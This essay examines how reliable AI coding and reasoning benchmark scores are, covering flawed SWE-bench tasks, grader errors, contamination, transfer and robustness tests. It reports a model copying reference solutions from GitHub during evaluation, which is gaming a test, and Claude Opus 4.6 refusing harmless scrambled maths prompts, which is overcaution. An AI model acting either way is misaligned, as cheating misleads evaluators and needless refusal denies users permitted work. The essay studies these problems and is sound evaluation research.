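OpenAI's counts imply a rough ceiling on honest scores, although the company did not publish one. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible without inside knowledge and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer would score 418/500, or 83.6%.

The leading score in February was just below this. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had assumed scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure 93.9% was possible. In July, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five runs. That score is equivalent to 480 tasks, so even if Opus 5 solved every sound task, it must have passed about 62 of the 82 flawed ones.

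The same calculation for SWE-bench Pro gives a ceiling of 72.6% (531 of 731 tasks) if the agents correctly identified the broken tasks, and 65.9% (482 of 731) if the engineers did. The reported score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on tasks the agents judged broken, or at least 105 on tasks the engineers judged broken.

Low-coverage tests explain part of the excess, since they make a task easier to pass. If every task whose main flaw is low coverage counts as passable, the ceilings rise to about 76.7% and 75.4%. That still leaves 26 or 36 passes unexplained.

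Some of these may be good guesses. OpenAI described the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the difficult ones can still be passed. A model might happen to choose the name get_annotation, or notice the other two faults in nthroot_mod and fix them. Stronger models are probably better at guessing what a project's programmers would have done, which is partly a real skill. The auditors may also have been too harsh on some tasks.

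Memory could also help, as it apparently did with edit_only. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for this. According to a summary of its SWE-bench results, another Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, giving less weight to similarities that any competent solution would share. *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Mythos Preview's gains persisted at every threshold for removing suspicious tasks, so wholesale copying from memory is unlikely to explain the jump to 93.9%. But a check that relies heavily on copied code and comments could easily miss a patch that takes only one parameter name from memory.

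A model with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points, more than the gap between 80.3% and even the lower ceiling. The paper doesn't name the model, so copying may not explain the 80.3% score.

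Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check which broken tasks each model passed.

### What the repaired benchmark revealed

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is a reply by Dan and colleagues at Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company that made the original benchmark. They reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that automated audits had flagged.

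The engineers generally left the hidden tests unchanged. If a test checked for a behaviour that the instruction did not mention, they added that behaviour to the instruction. If the test itself was wrong, they discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the revised task from the new text alone.

In total, 480 tasks, or 66%, needed repair or removal. This figure measures something different from OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, often so that the grader ran only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The defects closest to those OpenAI described were unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and insufficient tests. One of these was the main defect in 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to the figure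 from OpenAI's agents.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, or 99.4%. Anthropic had reported 79.2% for the same model on the original. The number of solved tasks rose from about 579 to 638, even though the repaired benchmark has 89 fewer tasks and the model could no longer look up solutions online. The two tests used different set-ups, but the original score must have considerably understated the model's ability.

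A fault in the old grader hid some of that ability. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct solution also had to update an example file. The hidden tests included their own changes to this file, and when a model had already edited it, the grader could not apply those changes and marked the attempt as a failure. Across the benchmark, this fault caused 44 runs by two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, to be marked as failures, including some with correct patches.

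Other failures came from missing instructions. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the hidden test expected an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions didn't mention removing the ".app" ending, so models reported "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it afterwards.

The new instructions probably made some tasks easier as well as fairer, since they give the model more information about what the tests require. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking the internet does not stop a model from reproducing a solution from its training data. The 99.4% may therefore still be partly due to memorisation. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the best models were failing a fifth of the original tasks because the programming was too hard for them.

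### How often the graders are wrong

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a May 2026 comparison by Datacurve of grading errors in SWE-bench Pro and its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had an AI model judge whether the patches worked. By this measure, SWE-bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

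Thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve had a stake in the result. *TestJack* (2026) later found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks also had underspecified prompts, although their authors had written them from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because an unclear prompt is harmless when the official tests accept solutions based on either reading. In one DeepSWE task, for example, the tests check only a setting in which both readings give the same result.

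*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for overly strict tests across SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Two AI models from different companies read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models judged that some of these fixes would fail. On tasks with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

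The audits flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. In one of the Verified tasks, a date-selection form in Django crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The task description requires only that the form stop crashing, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returned the date as entered, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would fail.

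The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could be harder, so to check whether the tests were unfair, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' excessive requirements. The unfixed code still had to fail each loosened test, and the original fix had to pass it. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed the loosened ones.

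Loosening any test will let more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the patches that had failed these tests passed the loosened versions. Most of those patches came from five tasks, and the ones they inspected in four of the tasks had missed a case that the original test was right to check. The comparison supports the judges' flags, but one judge was also the model that loosened the tests, and a patch that passes a loosened test can still be wrong.

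If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Twenty-eight would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat the gains as an upper limit.

Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests designed to catch plausible but incorrect patches. On 251 of the 500 Verified tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed, and scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. In a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the new tests rejected previously passing patches on 97, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. Even a correct patch may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass.

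On SWE-bench Verified, correcting for strict tests raises scores and correcting for weak tests lowers them by a roughly similar amount. The corrections partly cancel out, so the average score may be closer to the truth than either audit alone suggests. The ranking is less reliable. Aggarwal and Hu note that the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all 30 top submissions.

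## How much of a gain comes from training aimed at the test?

A model that recites a SWE-bench patch has clearly seen the answer. Training can also raise a benchmark score in less obvious ways, some of which are good practice. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A model's training data might contain this exact problem and its solution, or a paraphrase of it. It might also contain something equivalent in meaning, such as a different list-flattening function written by a programmer who had never heard of MBPP.

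Copies, paraphrases and equivalents of test items all count as contamination. But a developer could also train the model on thousands of other short Python exercises that don't match any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as malpractice. Practice on similar exercises might make the model a better programmer, whereas a copied answer helps with only one question. Measuring how much the model has improved requires testing transfer, which is how far the gain carries over to tasks outside the benchmark.

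Some developers aim at benchmarks from the start of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that chooses data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, by scoring documents on their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so this is far from copying the test.

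### How to look for contamination

Developers usually search the training data for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3, and 50 characters with GPT-4. These filters catch copies but miss most rewording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried several filters on training examples already identified as equivalent to test problems. The best one removed 6.5% of the examples matching problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. For MBPP, no filter removed more than 0.3%.

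To find the equivalents, the team used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each test problem, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the closest embeddings and had an AI model judge a hundred of these from each dataset. A pair counted as equivalent if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem. On 190 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, the model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-matches. But it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem formed part of the other, so the method probably undercounts equivalents.

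It also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose developers publish theirs. Outsiders can question a closed model about a test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but a model that learned from an equivalent problem may have no test wording to repeat. Outsiders can also compare a closed model's scores on questions written before and after its training, or on two related benchmarks. If a model improves on one set of detective stories but not on another, its developers may have trained it on something close to the first set. This comparison only works if the model can score well above chance on both.

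### What soft contamination does to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues call training on equivalents "soft contamination". They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which developers use to train a model further after pretraining. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had included these copies by mistake and have since dealt with them.

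The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that most working programmers have done, and any large collection of code will include it. The effect of such data on the score is more important.

To measure this, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further) on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, training on equivalents of 125 problems raised accuracy on the other 125 from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The model had seen no duplicates of those other problems, so it must have learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not equivalents made little difference.

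Meanwhile, the model's score on True Detective, a separate set of detective stories, stayed at about 28%. The team calls this "shallow generalization" because the model improved on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on a related one. However, True Detective was a weak control, since random guessing scores about 24% and the stories may therefore have been too hard for the model to show any improvement.

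The pattern did not hold on every benchmark. On ZebraLogic, training on equivalents barely helped, and one version lowered the score from 36.9% to about 28%. On MBPP, training on equivalents raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46.4% to 53.6%. Accuracy on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned some programming that was useful outside MBPP.

The team also tested a more realistic proportion of equivalents. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP problem, about 40% were equivalents of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. To imitate this rate, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with MuSR equivalents, four for each of 125 problems. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than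 half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse late in training.

This dose is realistic for each problem, but it meant that MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the training data, and the models were trained on that data ten times. Developers probably wouldn't give a small reasoning benchmark so much weight unless they were aiming at it.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that developers will train for popular tests and propose giving every model the same training for a test before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

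The team compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around the time that developers began to report adding exercise-like material to pretraining. To compare models trained with different amounts of computation, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

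where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same material before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, and the difference between the two groups' scores was no longer statistically significant.

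Other experiments support this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models gained a similar lead over the rest, and the lead disappeared after both groups received further training. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead in this format, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format made the newer models' lead disappear. Their lead apparently came from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from greater knowledge of the subjects.

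The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 problems can teach a model a substantial amount of school mathematics. An older model that catches up this way has learned something useful, and the newer models' scores were real in the sense that those models could already solve such problems for their users. But the results after equal preparation cast doubt on the idea that the newer models' developers had found a better way to turn computation into ability. After the adjustment, apparent progress per unit of computation since November 2023 was only a sixth as large. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with one moving by 21.

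Equal preparation also changed the evidence for "emergence", in which models perform at chance until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. On MMLU, older models began to improve at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the amount used for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount used for one with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%. Some of the apparent jump had come from small models' inability to handle the test format.

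### Do rankings agree after equal training?

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, then equal preparation should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 versions.

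Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two typical benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor, which correlated with pretraining compute, explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

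The fine-tuning might have created this agreement artificially. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. Among models that had only been pretrained, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning closely matched benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed.

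The 24 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, none involves programming, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. The method measures a model's potential after further training, which matters more to a company that plans to adapt a model than to one that wants to use it as it is. It is also hard to apply to the best-known models, because many benchmarks come without training data and some companies do not make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

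The choice of training data causes another problem. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on sets of 1,000 examples from different sources, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. They propose a method that needs almost no data. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer. It then attempts the benchmark's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards its most common answer to each, without using the answer key.

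Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and to versions of it that various teams had trained to reason better. Those versions had a reported average lead of 27 points over the original, which almost vanished after the method was applied. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage. Because the method has models practise on the test questions, they also ran it on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, where scores were nearly as high.

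They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the original model may have caught up partly by learning the same skills as the improved versions. The experiment shows that a model can learn those skills with little training, but it does not show that the improved versions had gained nothing.

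### What else improves when a model trains for SWE-bench?

Shibaev and colleagues, mostly at the software company JetBrains, directly tested whether training on one kind of coding task improves performance on others. They compared seven public models, which other teams had post-trained on SWE-bench-style issue fixing, with their base models. If the training had made the models better programmers, they should also have improved at other work on Django, the project that supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

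The researchers built three tests from 359 functions in Django's code. In method generation, the model writes a missing function from its description. In method completion, it is given the first half of a function and writes the rest. In repair, it is given a file with one broken function and the resulting error messages, and must find and fix the fault. The researchers graded the answers with Django's own tests. They also added LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, to check for transfer to less similar tasks.

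The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost relative to its base model.

| Post-trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
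| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. They got worse in 18 of the 28 other comparisons and better in 10. Skywork-SWE, for example, rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 41.8% on repair, the test most like fixing a reported bug.

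Many of the smaller changes could be noise. With 359 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the team ran each test only once. The large losses are less likely to be noise, but SWE-agent-LM-7B alone accounts for more than half of the net loss on the Django tests. Most strikingly, the table shows only small gains outside SWE-bench, none above 4.7 points.

The same thing happened when Shibaev and colleagues themselves fine-tuned two base models on each of the three Django tasks, using 3,180 other functions from the project. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, performance rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13. The larger model's repair score dropped from 47.4% to 24.5% after fine-tuning on completion.

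Some of the losses are weak evidence about programming ability. Across the seven public models, 47% of the answers that changed from right to wrong on the Django tests failed because of their format. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its code in the tags used by its usual harness, which the grader could not read. In the other 53%, the code itself was wrong.

The Django tests also ran without a harness, although the public models had been trained to work inside one. To see how much this mattered, the team repeated method generation with a harness that allowed ten steps. The 32-billion-parameter base model solved only 8.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 64.1% when it received the file and wrote the answer directly. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% with ten steps and 63.5% with 75, the latter about the same as the base model without a harness.

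The base model could evidently write most of these functions but could not use the tools to navigate the codebase. Much of the SWE-bench gain may therefore come from learning to operate a harness. This skill is useful because programmers now mostly use AI through such tools, but it is much narrower than general coding ability.

The models in these experiments have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may keep more of their other skills during training. Size seems to have helped even within this range. On method generation, SWE-agent-LM-32B kept to the required format and improved slightly, while the 7-billion-parameter version's performance collapsed.

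### The student who drilled for contests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks narrow training may also explain some odd behaviour in the most advanced models. He made the argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever was puzzled that models could do so well on hard evaluations and still make basic mistakes. For example, a model might fix a bug the user pointed out but introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

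Sutskever's explanation begins with the choice of training data. In pretraining, developers use nearly all the text they can get, so they do not have to decide which tasks matter. For reinforcement learning, they have to build specific tasks, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams doing this. People who want good results on launch day will ask what training would help with the evaluations, and Sutskever thinks this often happens inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly from one task to another, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

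Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student but are more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

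The comparison shows why the same score can mean different things after different amounts of preparation, which is also the reason for training every model equally before a test. It does not show that drilling does harm, because the second student may do better later simply because anyone who succeeds after 100 hours must be unusually talented.

Sutskever offered the argument as a possible explanation and gave no measurements. Patel pointed out that developers could respond either by adding a much wider range of training tasks, so that the model also practises judgement and good design, or by looking for methods that let a model learn more general lessons from each task.

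### Transfer in larger models

The best recent evidence that targeted training can transfer comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. They work for Surge AI, which built the tasks. About 1,000 of the tasks follow the SWE-bench format, and the other 700 require the model to produce something through the command line.

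The reward was the share of the requested checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. A model that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, and one that met all 12 but broke an existing feature earned nothing. Partial credit matters on hard tasks because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail all of eight attempts, and a pass-or-fail reward would then give it nothing to learn from.

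The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are much longer than any it trained on, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that the model had not trained with, and four came out after the team had collected its training tasks. Mehta and colleagues also checked that no training task overlapped with the benchmarks.

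These results suggest that the model learned more than the conventions of one benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro was the closest match to the training and showed the smallest gain, although its faulty tests may have left little room for improvement. On DeepSWE, half of the base model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, the researchers found that it was more careful than the base model to implement every requirement and check for damage to existing features. They conclude that the training taught the model to finish work properly.

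The team ran each benchmark once, and the four-task difference on SWE-Marathon is small. All six benchmarks grade with hidden tests, as the training did, so the results do not show whether the code improved in ways that tests miss.

The contrast with the JetBrains results is probably smaller than it looks. Mehta and colleagues tested the model on tasks carried out inside a harness, as in its training, while most of the Django tests asked for a single answer without one. The training methods also differed. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, was the only one of the seven JetBrains models that improved in more comparisons than it declined in, though it also started from a newer base model. Surge AI has reported transfer between less similar tasks. After training on office tasks with no software engineering, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to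 26.3%.

Gains from reinforcement learning do not always transfer to other tasks, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task.

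Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. On 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question across repeated attempts before training and 2.66 afterwards. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of picking a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, S is the set of strategies that training favoured on similar problems, and M is the set that works on the new one. Suppose a model originally tries exhaustive search half the time, binary search 30% of the time and a formula 20% of the time, and training favours the last two. If the new problem needs binary search, the chance of success doubles from 30% to 60%. If it needs exhaustive search, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

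Real training does not follow this theory strictly, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. But the theory explains how the same training could help with one task and hurt another. It also suggests that a broader starting point should help, and *Parallel-SFT* (2026) found some evidence of this. When Llama-3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning in one programming language, the gains did not carry over to other languages, and performance in those languages sometimes fell. The gains carried over better if the model had first been trained on the same programs written in several languages.

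Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the leading closed models, but they can give those models tasks that developers are unlikely to have targeted. Shibaev and colleagues ran eight of them on the Django tests. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three tests, scoring 79.7% against 61.8% on repair. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion but scored 7 points lower on repair. Django's code is public, so the models may have memorised some of the functions. Even so, most of the newer models' gains extended to tasks outside the usual benchmarks, unlike the gains of the small models trained for SWE-bench.

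## Do high scores show reasoning that survives a change in the question?

Researchers can also test a closed model by changing something in a benchmark question that should not matter, while keeping the underlying problem the same. The model should still answer correctly if its reasoning is robust, but often won't if it memorised the original answer.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes a problem that a schoolchild could solve. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The table shows some ways to alter the problem.

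| Change | Example | What a new mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Jessica and Claire become Amina and Ruth | The model relied on the exact text |
| Numbers | Jessica is nine years older and Claire will be 31, so the answer is 38 | The model remembered "24", or the new arithmetic is harder |
| Wording | Claire, who turns 20 two years from now, is six years younger than Jessica | The model relied on familiar phrasing |
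| Irrelevant fact | A new sentence gives the age of Claire's father | The model tries to use every number in the problem |
| Contradiction | A new sentence makes Claire the elder | The model follows a routine without checking that the problem makes sense |
| Answer order | In a multiple-choice version, 24 moves from option B to option D | The model remembered the letter or favours certain positions |
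| Programming language | The model must write a program for the problem in an obscure language instead of Python | The model can apply the method only in familiar languages, or doesn't know the new one |

Even a small alteration to a problem can change more than the tester intended. In the survey's version with an irrelevant fact, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. A language model that had solved the original problem got this one wrong. The added fact doesn't affect the answer, but it implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, so a careful reader might wonder whether the problem contains a mistake.

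The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems that differ only in names or in how numbers are written. It counts "flips", where a model solves the original problem but not the altered version. Comparing average scores can hide flips, because gains on some problems cancel losses on others.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) applies a stricter rule to problems that a model solves every time. It uses seven kinds of rewrite and takes the largest fall in accuracy:

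Δ = max (a₀ − aᵣ),

where a₀ is the accuracy on the original and aᵣ the accuracy on rewrite r. The model's success counts as robust if Δ is at most 10 percentage points and "spurious" if it is at least 25.

Under this rule, ordinary unreliability can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem 90% of the time, regardless of wording, and the testers run each version ten times. If the model happens to solve the original all ten times, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the seven rewrites will score at least 25 points lower.

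### From GSM1k to current models

Two tests from 2024, both based on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, made this kind of check well known. For one of them, GSM1k, Scale AI had people write more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had learned GSM8K too closely, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of this. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) puts the largest gaps between the two sets of scores at 8%, and also cites a finding that changing the order of the answer choices in MMLU lowered accuracy by up to 13%.

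Apple's GSM-Symbolic turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Scores generally fell, and they varied between versions of the same problem. Adding irrelevant clauses to some problems lowered scores by as much as 65%.

Newer models do much better on these problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in original and modified form. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified problems. The model's answers went from right to wrong on 1.8% of the problems, which implies that about 0.5% went from wrong to right. Letting the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust. GSM-Symbolic had been public for well over a year by then, so some of the improvement over older models may come from training on similar variations.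 Even so, changing the names or numbers in a school problem now has little effect on the accuracy of a model of this kind.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for a link between contamination and sensitivity to wording. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and, for 13.8% of them, found much of the question's text along with the correct answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions and tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on them. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the questions were paraphrased, and by 7.0 points when a description replaced the name of the key person or idea. With these descriptions, the drop reached 19.8 points in both law and ethics, which they attribute to contamination.

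This is weak evidence for their explanation. The drops were larger in law and ethics than in science and mathematics, even though law and ethics belong to categories with less contamination. Describing a legal idea instead of naming it may simply make a question harder. The data also have problems. Two tables that should agree give the average drop as 7.0 and 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the unaltered questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the grader could not read many of its answers.

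### When the text becomes hard to read

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes much stranger changes to harder problems. It alters the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. In one version the words run backwards, and in another the letters wind through a grid. For the less obvious changes, the prompt includes instructions for recovering the original text.

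GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. Some smaller open models lost about half their accuracy. Qwen3-30B's, for example, fell by 47%, although it did well on the original problems.

Scores can drop here for reasons other than failure at mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound through the grid in rows and 65% when it wound through in columns. The mathematics was identical, but the columns split words into separate letters, which are awkward for models that usually read text in larger pieces. The researchers also stopped each attempt at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so a model could fail by using too many tokens to decode the text.

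Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, 52%, for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to hide forbidden instructions. The refusals are a problem for anyone with such a prompt, but we can't tell from them whether the model could have solved the mathematics.

To remove the difficulty of decoding, the team also put several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Their accuracy therefore depended partly on the surrounding text, even when the problem was easy to read.

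### The same problems in Brainfuck

Sharma and Chopra changed the programming language instead. EsoLang-Bench uses five "esoteric" languages, which have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Four move along a row of memory cells or change the number in a cell by one, and the other four handle loops, input and output. A Shakespeare program is a play in which the characters' compliments and insults set the values of variables. About 685,000 GitHub projects have the topic label for Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

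The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the full documentation for each language and required every solution to pass six tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 also had the best result in any esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any of the five esoteric languages.

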